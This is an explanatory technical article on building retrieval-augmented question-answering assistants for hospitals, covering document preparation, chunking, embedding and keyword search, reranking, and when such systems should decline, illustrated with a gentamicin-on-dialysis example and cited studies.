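# Retrieval-augmented question answering in hospitals, and how to make the system decline when its documents hold no answer

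## What the system does and when it should decline

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this by training on very large amounts of text, and much of the factual content of that text is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its parameters without looking anything up.

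This is a weak basis for an answer in a hospital. The main reasons, according to *Digital Health Revolution in Saudi Arabia*, a 2026 review of health technology, are that the knowledge may be out of date, clinicians cannot easily check what an answer rests on, and the answer may contain hallucinations. A hallucination is a statement that is false or that the source does not support. It usually reads as smoothly as a true statement.

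In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a fixed collection of documents, called the knowledge base, for relevant passages, and a language model writes its answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under this name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They used Wikipedia as the knowledge base and suggested a medical index as a possible later use.

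### From question to answer in five steps

A hypothetical hospital has a guideline for gentamicin, an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys and can damage the kidneys and hearing if too much builds up. The guideline covers patients with normal or reduced kidney function. It contains nothing on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood in place of the kidneys and also removes some of the drug. A doctor asks the hospital's assistant what dose to give a patient on dialysis.

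1. Split. Long before the doctor's question, software cuts every document into short pieces called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. The gentamicin guideline yields perhaps ten, one of them holding the dosing table for reduced kidney function.
2. Index. A second, smaller model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The index stores these lists.
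3. Retrieve. The same kind of model turns the doctor's question into an embedding, and the search returns the chunks that lie closest to it. Most systems use top-k retrieval: they return the k best-scoring chunks, five for example, however low the scores are. Here the table for reduced kidney function probably comes first, because the guideline has nothing closer.
4. Assemble the prompt. Software puts the retrieved text, known as the context, together with the question and some standing instructions. The result is the prompt, which is everything the model receives.
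5. Write. The language model produces an answer from the prompt.

Hasan, Salman and colleagues (2026) describe a recent version, CareConnect, in *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*. It books appointments and answers patients' questions about parking, visiting rules and preparation for blood tests. It splits documents into chunks of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 50 tokens, and retrieves five chunks per question. Hasan and colleagues combined two ready-made commercial models without training either, whereas Lewis and colleagues had trained their search and their writing model together.

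None of the five steps checks whether the context contains the answer. If the doctor's question retrieves a dosing table about gentamicin and kidneys, the model can write a confident dose even if the table doesn't contain the one the doctor needs. The model can also answer from parametric knowledge, which it learned in training. When no retrieved document contained the correct answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly on one standard test set. The researchers counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy out a passage. On a ward, the benefit is mixed at best, because the other 88% of answers were wrong and a reader cannot tell from the wording whether a dose came from the guideline or from training.

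### Why hospitals want it anyway

A model's general medical knowledge comes from many countries and years, but nurses and doctors have to follow the rules of their own hospital. Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has more than 4,000 policies, and new staff in particular struggle to find the right one. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation built an assistant called Policy Chat for them. One of its sample questions is whether staff need to count instruments for a hernia repair, and the answer depends on Duke's own policy about incisions. The correct answer can also depend on where in Duke the question comes from, and the developers found it critical to make the model name each policy it used and the part of Duke it applied to.

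Documents also change, and replacing a document is much easier than retraining a model. Lewis and colleagues tested this by replacing only the system's index, using questions about 82 world leadership posts whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 Wikipedia as its knowledge base, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 Wikipedia it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2016 index, it named only 4% of the 2018 leaders. A hospital assistant will likewise keep answering from a superseded guideline if that guideline stays in the knowledge base.

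Staff must also be able to check an answer. Policy Chat links each reply to the policies behind it. Shankar, Wong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* that RAG suits health care because hospitals can curate their guidelines, formularies and protocols, track the versions, and have the model cite them.

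Policy Chat is an assistant for staff. *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model* describes a Brazilian ward assistant for infection-treatment protocols. North Bay Regional Health Centre's *NBRHC among the first in the world* announces a system that answers surgical patients' questions around the clock. According to CTV News, its answers draw on no external information.

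### When no good answer is possible

A system declines, or abstains, when it replies that it cannot answer from its documents. It should do so when the context is not sufficient. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. This test does not require knowing the right answer, so a system can apply it while a user is waiting.

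Joren and colleagues would let a model answer when the context and the model's parametric knowledge (what it learned in training) are together enough. A hospital needs a stricter rule. The model can use that knowledge to interpret the question, for instance to recognise "gent" as gentamicin, but the dose has to come from the documents.

A context can fall short in several ways, and they call for different responses.

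| Situation | A version of the gentamicin case | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The topic is absent from the knowledge base | The hospital has no document on gentamicin | Decline and name someone to ask |
| The topic is present, the asked case is not | The guideline stops at reduced kidney function; the patient is on dialysis | Decline, and state what the guideline does cover |
| The answer exists, but the search missed it | The kidney unit has its own dialysis protocol, which did not come up | Search again; decline if that fails |
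| Documents conflict or are out of date | Two versions of the guideline give different doses | Use the version in force if the records settle which it is; otherwise show the conflict and decline to choose |
| The question is ambiguous | "What dose in kidney failure?", with no mention of dialysis | Ask back |
| The question needs the patient's own data | "Is the next dose due for the patient in bed 4?" | Look in the record if the system has access, or ask for the data; otherwise decline |

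The first two rows are unanswerable questions, meaning that the knowledge base does not contain their answers, even if they are known elsewhere. The doctor's question about dialysis belongs here although pharmacology textbooks deal with it. Not all researchers use the word this way. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a set of test conversations for RAG systems, counts a question as unanswerable when the person writing it could find no relevant passage. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a broader test of when models abstain, separates questions that have no agreed answer from questions that could be answered with more context. The doctor's question resembles only the second kind, so a good score on the first kind is poor evidence that a model will decline it.

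Questions on a topic the documents don't cover at all are usually easier to handle. Shankar and colleagues contrast questions from outside medicine, such as one about finance, with near-scope questions, which are medical but lie just beyond what the documents cover. Their examples include applying a diabetes protocol for pregnancy to adults who are not pregnant, and asking about a site's own policies when the system has none of them. They consider near-scope questions hazardous because such questions resemble ones the system can answer, and so lead it to give persuasive but unsafe replies.

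*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) argues that a model without the necessary knowledge in effect answers a different question from the one the user asked. In the gentamicin case, that different question is probably what dose to give a patient with very poor kidney function. The guideline may answer it correctly, and every number in the reply may match the table, but the reply is still wrong for a patient on dialysis. Joren and colleagues make the related point that a model may combine facts stated in the context but should not supply a link that the context lacks. Just as knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish where Bob was born, a rule for poor kidney function does not establish a rule for dialysis.

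The case in the third row of the table is hard to handle because the model's context lacks the answer, just as in the first two, and doesn't show whether the hospital has no dialysis protocol or the search missed it. Such search failures are common. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), a small comparison of six search systems on 51 questions, the evidence failed to reach the model on 4 to 15 questions, depending on the system, and on 13 with embedding search. A second search, with other words or in other documents, is therefore worth trying before the system declines. If it still declines, the reply should report only the search result, such as "I found nothing on dialysis in the gentamicin guideline", because "the hospital has no guidance on dialysis" may be false.

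Joren and colleagues explicitly define a context with contradictory information as insufficient, so their definition covers conflicting documents. Outdated documents are a harder problem because the definition allows a sufficient context to contain an incorrect answer. A guideline withdrawn last year can be complete, clear and consistent, and therefore count as sufficient. Only information from outside the text, such as a version number or an expiry date, shows that it is outdated. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a 2026 review, recommends that developers of guideline assistants test version control and performance after a guideline update before clinicians rely on the assistants.

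An ambiguous question lacks information that the system needs from the user. The grading rules in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) allow either a clarifying question or a reply that covers several interpretations. A clarifying question is safer when the user asks about a drug dose, because a hurried reader may take the first number on the screen. Not every incomplete question needs one, though. If a nurse has asked Policy Chat how to drape a patient for surgery and then types "What about a craniotomy?", the software can use the earlier exchange to write out the full question before it searches. A question can also rest on a mistake, as when someone asks which page of the gentamicin guideline lists dialysis doses and no page does. The assistant should then correct the mistake, because an apology alone would leave the user believing that the page exists.

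Guidelines contain rules for kinds of patients, so a question about one patient also requires facts that guidelines don't contain. The Brazilian assistant gets these facts from the user. It calculates a pneumonia severity score from the patient's age, blood pressure and other details, and adjusts its answer to the score. An assistant can also be connected to the record system. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that searches patient data as well as internal and regional documents; 1,028 people used it over five months. Such access would let an assistant find out that a patient is on dialysis, but it would still be unable to find a dialysis dose in the guideline if the guideline doesn't give one.

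A system can also decline too often. In *Beyond Top-K*, five of the 51 questions had no answer in the document, and the system using embedding search still answered four of them. Another system declined all five, but it also declined eight questions that the document did answer. Declining a question that the knowledge base answers is a false refusal, and staff who get many of them will go back to asking a colleague.

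A decline that includes a guess at the answer may be worse than either. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, describes replies that contain both a statement that the model cannot answer and a guess. A tired doctor could well remember only the guess. In the gentamicin case, a useful reply would give no dose, state that the guideline covers normal and reduced kidney function but not dialysis, link to it, and direct the doctor to the kidney team or the on-call pharmacist.

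### Declining for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

An assistant may also decline a question because answering would be dangerous or outside its permitted role, whatever its documents contain. Wen and colleagues cover both reasons for declining with three scores, each between 0 and 1: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its draft answer, and how well the question and answer fit human values, including safety. If any score is 0, the system abstains fully. If all three are 1, it answers. For other values, the designer chooses how to combine the scores. The dialysis question shows why one score cannot replace the others. The model may be very confident because its training data included dialysis doses, and a doctor's request for a dose is legitimate, so only the answerability score gives the system a reason to decline.

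Another system can decline the same question for safety reasons. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, present a diagnostic assistant for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa that refuses all requests for drug doses, and their example is gentamicin for a newborn. They reason that a small model will ordinarily answer such a question even if its instructions forbid it, and that a wrong dose is the most harmful output the system could produce. They therefore put the refusal in ordinary program code, which screens the user's text before the model receives it. The code looks for a request and a hazard together, because a drug name by itself may only be part of the patient's history. It made no mistakes on 21 test inputs, a small but encouraging result. Aletheia would refuse the doctor's question even if a complete dialysis protocol were available. CareConnect has a similar filter for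 emergencies and requests for medical advice.

A fixed rule works for forbidden topics because they are known in advance and can be recognized from the wording of the request. The wording doesn't show whether the documents contain an answer. "What is the dose in reduced kidney function?" and "What is the dose on dialysis?" are the same sort of request, but the documents may answer one and not the other, and the system can find that out only by checking them.

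Declining for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety are easy to confuse, since both tend to produce "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", and they partly overlap inside the model. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions: one that a model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should refuse for safety, and a harmless, answerable counterpart to each. In the internal activity of six models, the shift from answering to declining and the shift from answering to refusing pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also identified the knowledge cases with 80 to 86% accuracy. One trained on the knowledge cases identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy,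 not far above guessing.

Their knowledge questions were mostly about things that do not exist, and the models had no retrieved documents, so the findings apply only loosely to a hospital's RAG system. Builders still have reason to test the two behaviours separately, because training a model to be more cautious about harm may also change how often it declines for lack of knowledge. Users also need to know why the system declined. A doctor who reads that the guideline does not cover dialysis knows to ring the pharmacist, but if the message says only that the assistant cannot help with doses, the doctor may conclude that the guideline is not worth opening.

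## Preparing hospital documents and splitting them into chunks

An assistant that answers only from its documents repeats any errors in them. A hospital may have different versions of the same guideline on its intranet, on a ward's shared drive and in a scan of an old printout. Preparation therefore starts with deciding which documents to include and who is responsible for each.

### Choosing documents and keeping them current

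Every document needs a named owner, such as the lead infection pharmacist for the gentamicin guideline. The owner confirms that the document is in force, sets its next review date, and tells the people who run the assistant when something changes. Staff also need a rule for which documents to exclude. For *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) assembled about 360 pages of advice for patients recovering from surgery. They chose texts from reputable academic or professional bodies that reflected current standard care, and excluded any that departed from guidelines. They collected the texts in April 2025, and a hospital would have to repeat the selection as practice changed.

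Even the newest guideline can lag behind practice. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) offered ten chatbots to patients with rheumatic diseases, mainly through 13 centres in Germany, from September 2025 to January 2026. Each chatbot's knowledge base was the latest valid German guideline for one disease. In one of the 6,291 question and answer pairs, a chatbot replied that no JAK inhibitor (a type of anti-inflammatory drug) was specifically approved for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The reply matched the guideline, but regulators had since approved such drugs, and one user named two of them in feedback.

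A separate language model rated 79.1% of the answers fully correct, 14.9% partly correct and 6.0% incorrect. Its correctness ratings agreed well with those of two rheumatologists on a sample of 100 answers. The partly correct group includes both outdated statements and other small errors, so the number of outdated answers is unknown. A check for sufficient context would not have caught the reply about JAK inhibitors.

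The chatbots declined 263 questions, or 4.2%. A rheumatologist reviewed these and found that 45 were false refusals, because the guideline could have answered them. The other 218 give document owners a list of questions that patients ask and the guidelines don't answer. In some other cases, the chatbots gave clinically appropriate answers from knowledge learned in training, despite instructions to keep to the guideline. Such an answer may be more current than the guideline, but nobody can trace it to a source. Wilhelmi and colleagues call for more timely guideline updates and additional verified material.

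A hospital that can't wait for the next edition could add a short, dated correction with its own owner. The knowledge base then contains two documents that disagree, and ordinary retrieval doesn't detect this. *ARCagent* (2026) addresses this problem for ME/CFS, or chronic fatigue syndrome, on which authoritative guidelines contradict each other. It keeps all versions, including superseded ones, and looks for conflicts as part of the search. This suits a reader who wants to compare positions. Ward staff have to follow the version in force, so a hospital should probably move superseded versions to an archive that the assistant cannot search. If two current documents disagree, their owners should settle the matter before launch, though *Contradictions in Context* (2025) notes a lack of established guidelines for handling outdated and conflicting sources in medical RAG.

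### Getting the text out of the files

Many guidelines are PDF files, a format made for printing. A PDF may record where each number is on the page but not which table column it belongs to. Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models*, measured how much this matters. They asked GPT-4 Turbo 20 questions about hepatitis C and gave it the European guideline in increasingly tidy forms. They did not split the guideline into chunks, so chunking did not affect the results.

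| What the model received | All questions correct | Table questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No guideline | 43% | 28% |
| The guideline as it was | 67% | 44% |
| Cleaned text, tables as spreadsheet files | 78% | 60% |
| Consistent structure, tables rewritten as text lists | 90% | 96% |

The last step changed two things at once, but accuracy on questions about the running text stayed at 90%, so the rewritten tables probably account for most of the gain. Newer models read tables better, so the exact figures would differ today, but it still makes sense to convert the tables before working on the chunks.

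Lin and Du (2026), in *From PDF to Evidence*, turn every table row into a separate unit and attach the column headers and caption to it. A row of the gentamicin table would then contain the drug, the range of kidney function, the dose and the interval, each with its label. They tested this on 26 guidelines with 199 questions. For questions that depend on a table, the first five results included the exact row or other element 75% of the time, compared with 51% when they stored each page element without its surroundings. For questions about running text, their method did worse, at 44% compared with 54%, because its text units combined several paragraphs.

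Flowcharts are harder to prepare. Lin and Du store each arrow, with the condition written on it, as a unit, but they built such units for only one guideline, and their system found the right element for 13% of 15 flowchart questions. *Guideline2Graph* (Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that reading a guideline in one pass often breaks the path where a chart continues on another page. Its method converts the parts separately and then joins them, with good results on a single prostate guideline. For a hospital with a few dozen flowcharts, it may be safer to have a clinician write out each path as a sentence.

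Another option is to skip text extraction. *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) describes a system that stores 7,001 guideline pages as images, to preserve tables, flowcharts and dosing thresholds, and searches the images directly. Lin and Du tried a different image search and found the right page among the first five results for only 50% of questions, compared with 88% using their text units. This result may not apply to the eye-care system, which uses another search model, but it is a reason to test image search before relying on it.

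A scan without a text layer yields no text, so the search never finds the file even though it appears in the list of loaded documents. The assistant then declines questions that the hospital believes it has covered. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in which the model reads scanned attachments as page images and is instructed not to replace unclear numbers on forms with plausible ones. Conversion can also introduce errors. When the team checked its 180 test questions, it found one reference answer that agreed with the document collection but reflected a conversion mistake. An assistant that relied on the collection would have cited the same mistake. For dose tables, somebody should compare every converted number with the original.

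### Attaching metadata

Metadata are labels stored with a piece of text. For the chunk that contains the gentamicin table they might look like this:

| Label | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Title and version | Gentamicin guideline, version 4 | Citing the source; excluding old versions |
| Owner | Lead infection pharmacist | Naming someone to ask when the system declines |
| Department | Adult wards | Leaving out rules for other departments |
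| Patient group | Adults not on dialysis | Showing whom the text does not cover |
| Review date | 1 March 2027 | Warning staff or withdrawing the text |
| Section | Dosing, reduced kidney function | Keeping the meaning of a passage cut from its heading |

Software can use the labels to narrow a search, as CareConnect does with its facility documents. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) compares filters at two levels, the guideline and the section within it. But wrong labels can make a filter exclude relevant documents. If someone has filed the dialysis protocol under "outpatients", a search filtered to inpatient wards will miss it.

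Labels also help when they are part of the searchable text. When Lin and Du removed the headings, captions and column names from their chunks and repeated a keyword search, the share of questions with the right page among the first five results fell from 81% to 77%. The language model should also receive the patient group and the review date. If these labels are stored only in the index, the model may answer from a table that excludes the patient in question.

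### How splitting works

Documents need to be split partly because many embedding models accept only a limited length of text. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a test of searches for clinical questions that guidelines don't cover, compared truncating each document at 512 tokens with splitting it into chunks of at most 512 tokens. With one embedding model, splitting raised the share of relevant documents among the first ten results from 66.0% to 86.7%.

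The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens and repeats the end of each chunk at the start of the next. This overlap gives a sentence at the border a chance to survive whole. If a document has N tokens, the chunk size is s and the overlap is o, the first chunk covers s tokens and each further chunk adds s − o new ones. So m chunks cover o + m(s − o) tokens, and the number of chunks needed is

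(N − o) / (s − o), rounded up to a whole number.

With CareConnect's settings of 512-token chunks and a 50-token overlap, a document of 6,000 tokens (about 4,500 English words) becomes 13 chunks, because (6,000 − 50) / (512 − 50) = 12.9. With Prabha and colleagues' settings of 2,048 and 128, it becomes 4 chunks, because (6,000 − 128) / (2,048 − 128) = 3.06, and the last chunk adds only 112 new tokens. A search that returns five chunks could deliver the whole document in the large chunks, but less than half of it in the small ones. Long guidelines produce many more chunks. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* split two German guidelines on stroke and narrowed neck arteries into 770 chunks of at most 1,024 characters.

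A small chunk usually covers one topic, so it is easy to find, but it may leave out the condition under which its content holds. A large chunk is more likely to include that condition, but it also mixes topics, so its embedding matches any one question less closely and the model has to find the relevant line in more text. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes a compromise called small-to-big, in which the software searches small chunks but gives the model the larger passage around the chunk it found.

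Software can also use the content to decide where to cut. Splitting by heading starts a new chunk at each section and divides a section further only if it is too long. Splitting by meaning compares the embeddings of neighbouring sentences and cuts where their similarity drops.

Writing or arranging units so that each answers one question takes the most work. Enda and colleagues keep their 7,954 files in this form, apart from index pages. One file might contain a section of a hospital manual, one clinical question from a guideline or the definition of one clinical scale. Staff revise a unit by replacing its file. A gentamicin unit could contain the dosing table, the patients it applies to and the blood tests required. The owner could also write a unit stating that the guideline gives no dose for patients on dialysis and that the kidney team decides. The assistant could then cite that unit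 when it declines to give a dose.

### How a cut can create or hide an answer

Suppose the owner of the gentamicin guideline adds a line above the dosing table: "These doses are for patients who are not on dialysis." The line ends at token 455, and the table runs from token 470 to token 700. With chunks of 512 tokens and an overlap of 50, the first chunk covers tokens 1 to 512 and the second covers tokens 463 to 974. The second chunk therefore contains the whole table but not the line that limits it, because the chunk starts eight tokens after the line ends.

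When the doctor asks for a dose for a patient on dialysis, the second chunk is likely to score well. If the first chunk is not retrieved, the model receives a complete table for gentamicin and poor kidney function, with nothing to show that the table excludes this patient. The question then looks answerable even though the documents don't answer it. Checking the draft answer against the retrieved text may not help, since the dose is in that text.

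Splitting a document in the wrong place can also make the system miss an answer. Suppose the kidney unit has a protocol with the heading "Gentamicin for patients on haemodialysis", and the heading falls at the end of a chunk. The next chunk begins with the dose and an instruction to give it after each session, but mentions neither gentamicin nor dialysis. The search may find the heading and miss the dose, so the system declines a question that the hospital's documents answer. Setting it to decline less often would only make it more likely to guess the dose.

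Repeating the heading and the limiting line in every chunk of a section prevents both errors. Software should also keep a table with its caption, or repeat the caption and column names for each row if the table is too long for one chunk.

### What experiments on clinical text have found

*Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* (Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of chunking methods. It compared four systems, built at the Mayo Clinic, that differed only in how they split a reference text on nose surgery. Each system retrieved five chunks and used Gemini 1.0 Pro, now an old model, to answer the same 30 questions about recovery. Two doctors rated the answers and settled their differences by discussion.

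| Way of splitting | Fully accurate answers | At least partly accurate | Retrieved chunks that were relevant | Relevant passages found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 13% | 50% | 17% | 40% |
| Six groups of similar sentences | 30% | 73% | 33% | 75% |
| Single statements, regrouped | 33% | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Adaptive | 50% | 87% | 50% | 88% |

The adaptive method adds sentences to a chunk while they stay on the same topic, up to about 500 words, and puts a short generated heading at the top. Gomez-Cabello and colleagues say it did best because surgeons write an instruction, its timing and its exceptions as one unit. Fixed-size chunks cut off timing and safety conditions, and grouping by similarity separated exceptions from the instructions they limited. Overlap also did harm because near-identical chunks took up places among the five results.

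The gap between 13% and 50% is large, but the test used only 30 questions about one operation, and only the difference in accuracy between adaptive and fixed-size chunks was statistically significant. The researchers also developed the adaptive method themselves and tuned it in pilot runs. Part of the gain may come from its generated headings, in which case adding headings to simpler chunks would also help. Even with the best method, half the answers were not fully accurate.

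Other clinical comparisons support the same conclusion, but their evidence is weaker. Giuffrè, Pugliese and colleagues (2025), in *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation*, split a hepatitis C guideline in three ways. The answers' similarity to expert answers was 55–70% with sentences, 60–78% with fixed chunks of 512 tokens and 81–90% with paragraphs marked by hand. However, similarity is a poor measure of accuracy. Kresevic and colleagues found no clear relation between several similarity scores and experts' grades. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, retrieval succeeded for 10 of 10 questions when a textbook was split by meaning, and for 8 of 10 when it was split into fixed-size chunks. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that fixed-size chunks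 of medical textbooks did about as well as no retrieval in preliminary tests, and uses chunks that stay within a section.

Two larger studies found that the splitting method matters much less. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on novels, encyclopedia articles and other general text. Fixed chunks of 512 with an overlap of 50 put a relevant chunk among the first five results for 87.7% of questions on average. The best method that completed every test, a form of splitting by meaning, reached 89.4%. Some methods ran for more than 48 hours without finishing, while fixed-size splitting took under a second. *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Mikkelsen, 2026) tested clinical notes and case reports. The splitting method explained only 0.2% of the variation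 in search results, while the choice of embedding model explained 40.8%. But the typical document had only about 400 tokens, so there was little to split.

Neither study measured the kind of error in the gentamicin example. Mikkelsen counted a search as successful if it returned any chunk of the right document, and Śmigielski and colleagues generally required only that a chunk overlap the passage with the answer. A dose table without its limiting line would pass both tests. The results are good evidence that elaborate methods are seldom worthwhile for finding plain prose, but they tell us little about guidelines in which one line decides whether a table applies.

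For most hospital documents, splitting by heading is a sensible start. In Lin and Du's tests, which used a search combining keywords and embeddings, this method put the right page in the top five results for 87% of questions, compared with 80% for fixed-size chunks and 88% for structured units, which take far more work to prepare. For dose tables, labelling the rows is worth the extra work. Before launch, the owner of each high-risk document should read its chunks one by one, without the original at hand, and check whether someone who hasn't read the document could tell which patients each chunk applies to.

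## Retrieving the passages

The index of a hospital's documents can hold thousands of chunks, but the model usually receives only five to twenty. The search chooses them by scoring every chunk for relevance to the question. It can compare meanings, using embeddings, or compare words, and many systems do both.

### Searching by meaning

The numbers in an embedding can stand for an arrow, and texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows agree:

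cosine similarity = (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₙcₙ) / (length of q × length of c)

Here q₁, q₂ and so on are the question's numbers, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the chunk's. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Two arrows pointing in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Real embeddings often have a thousand numbers or more, and nobody can tell what any single one means. Suppose there were only three, standing for gentamicin, kidneys and parking. The doctor's question about dialysis might be (3, 4, 0) and the dosing table for reduced kidney function (4, 3, 0). Both arrows have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96. A parking leaflet at (0, 1, 7) scores 4 / (5 × 7.07) = 0.11. The table therefore ranks far above the leaflet, although it gives no dose for dialysis.

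Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, built a system that answers questions from the guidelines of NICE, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. They scale every embedding vector to length 1 in advance, so computing the similarity of two vectors doesn't require dividing by their lengths. One example question is about dissolving a clot in a leg vein through a catheter when the patient has had symptoms for a month. The guideline section on this treatment scores 0.95, and a section on hormone replacement scores 0.15. The first section answers the question because it recommends considering the treatment if symptoms have lasted less than 14 days. Without that time limit, the section would not answer the question but would probably score almost as high.

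### Searching by words

Keyword search scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question. The standard formula, BM25, adds up one contribution for each word of the question:

contribution = IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / average L))

In this formula, f is how often the word occurs in the chunk, and L is the chunk's length. The designer sets k₁ and b.

Inverse document frequency (IDF) makes rare words count for more. It equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of chunks and n is the number that contain the word. If "gentamicin" occurs in 20 of an index's 10,000 chunks and "dose" in 2,000, their IDF values are 6.2 and 1.6, so the drug's name counts almost four times as much.

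The setting k₁ limits how much repeating a word raises a chunk's score. With k₁ at 1.2 and a chunk of average length, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, two occurrences by 1.38 and ten by 1.96, and the multiplier never reaches 2.2. The setting b corrects for length, because a long chunk is likely to contain any given word more often. With b at 0.75, a single occurrence in a chunk twice the average length multiplies the IDF by 0.71 instead of 1.

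BM25 is good at finding drug names, policy numbers and abbreviations, but it misses synonyms. If a question contains "dialysis", that word adds nothing to the score of a protocol that uses only "renal replacement therapy". BM25 also doesn't lower a chunk's score for lacking a word from the question, so a chunk that mentions gentamicin and doses but not dialysis can still rank first.

### Combining the two, and reranking

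The simplest combination is a weighted average. Prabha and colleagues, whose Mayo Clinic system answers questions about recovery from surgery, score each chunk as

score = α × similarity in meaning + (1 − α) × overlap in words

with α set to 0.4, which gives words slightly more weight than meaning. Suppose one chunk scores 0.9 for meaning and 0.3 for words, and another scores 0.6 for both. At α = 0.4 the second chunk wins, by 0.60 to 0.54. At α = 0.6 the first wins, by 0.66 to 0.60. When the researchers tried α = 0.2, the search favoured exact matches and ignored suitable text in other words. At 0.6 it sometimes returned passages that were on topic but clinically less precise.

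A weighted average needs both scores on the same scale, but BM25 scores have no fixed upper limit. Lewis, Thio and colleagues combine ranks instead. Each search method gives a chunk w / (c + rank) points, where w is the method's weight and c is a constant that reduces the advantage of the top ranks. With both weights at 1 and c at 60, a chunk that both methods rank third gets a total of 2/63 = 0.0317 points. It places above a chunk that one method ranks first and the other tenth, which gets 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307.

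Reranking rescores the best candidates with a slower model. Embedding search turns the question and the chunk into numbers separately, so it never compares their details. A reranker processes the question and one chunk together and scores how well they match, so it could in principle detect that a chunk covers the right drug but the wrong patients. It is too slow to run on every chunk. In the NICE study, scoring all 10,195 chunks for each of the 7,901 test questions would have meant running the reranker about 80 million times, so the researchers reranked only the top 15 chunks for each question.

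### How often the search finds the right chunk

Recall at k is the share of questions for which the correct chunk is among the first k results. If a question needs several chunks, it is the share of those chunks that the search finds. Lewis, Thio and colleagues measured it on 300 NICE guidelines, which they had split mainly by heading.

| Search method | Recall at 1 | Recall at 5 | Recall at 10 | Recall at 15 | Worst rank of a correct chunk |
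|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 48.2% | 80.6% | 88.7% | 92.4% | 9,908 |
| Best embedding model | 71.8% | 96.2% | 98.5% | 99.3% | 251 |
| Best embedding model and BM25 | 69.9% | 96.0% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 185 |
| The same, with reranking | 81.0% | 98.2% | 99.1% | 99.5% | Not measured |

Adding BM25 to the best embedding model made little difference. *AB-RAG* (2026), a study of general question answering, also found that the combination does not always perform best. According to the paper, when the embedding search is strong and the text is clean, BM25 mostly adds irrelevant passages that share words with the question. BM25 may help more with hospital documents full of abbreviations and scanning errors, so it's worth testing retrieval with and without it.

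Reranking helped most at the very top of the list, but recall at 15 stayed at 99.5% because the reranker only reordered those 15 chunks. *From Topical Relevance to Answerability* (2026) likewise notes that in conversational search, a reranker cannot recover a passage that the first search missed.

Retrieval would probably work less well on a ward than in this test. A language model wrote each test question from the chunk that counted as the correct result, so every question had an answer and probably shared some of the chunk's wording. Seven NHS clinicians also rated the system's answers to 70 other questions taken from the guidelines. When GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, they scored an average of 98.7% for accuracy. On average, each clinician marked one answer as unsafe, and most of the unsafe answers left out key details, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. Lewis, Thio and colleagues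 did not test whether the system declines when no guideline fits, and they say future work needs to do so.

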